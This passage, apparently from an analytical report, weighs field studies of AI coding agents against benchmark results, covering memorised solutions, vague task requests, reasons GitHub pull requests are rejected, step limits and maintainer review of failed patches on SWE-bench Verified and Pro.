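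These field studies don't directly test the effect of memorised solutions. In METR's maintainer study, agents worked on old public issues in famous repositories, where memory should have helped them, and their acceptance rate was still low. Memorisation may have raised their grades from both the automated tests and the maintainers. The study can't show how much worse the agents would do on new issues.

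Vague requests should lead to rework, and experiments with shortened task descriptions have shown that missing information lowers pass rates. In real work, the link between vague requests and rework is plausible but not established. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. Developers may have corrected the agent before they opened the pull request, and the company's records would not show those corrections.

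The reasons pull requests are rejected on GitHub don't settle this either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two studies with different results. In one, by Ehsani and colleagues, most rejected pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. The other covered only rejected pull requests with review comments and found mainly functional faults. A reviewer can see that the code does the wrong thing, but not whether the original request was unclear.

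Tight limits on runs should matter little in practice, since few users would stop an agent after 50 steps when it is making progress. The field studies don't vary the limits, so they can't test this.

Results on Verified give little support to the prediction that agents do better in real work than on benchmarks. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches and found a valid one for only one issue in 27. The prediction could still be true of the original Pro, which had more tests that were too strict. The maintainers of Pro's projects could test this directly by reviewing a random sample of failed patches.
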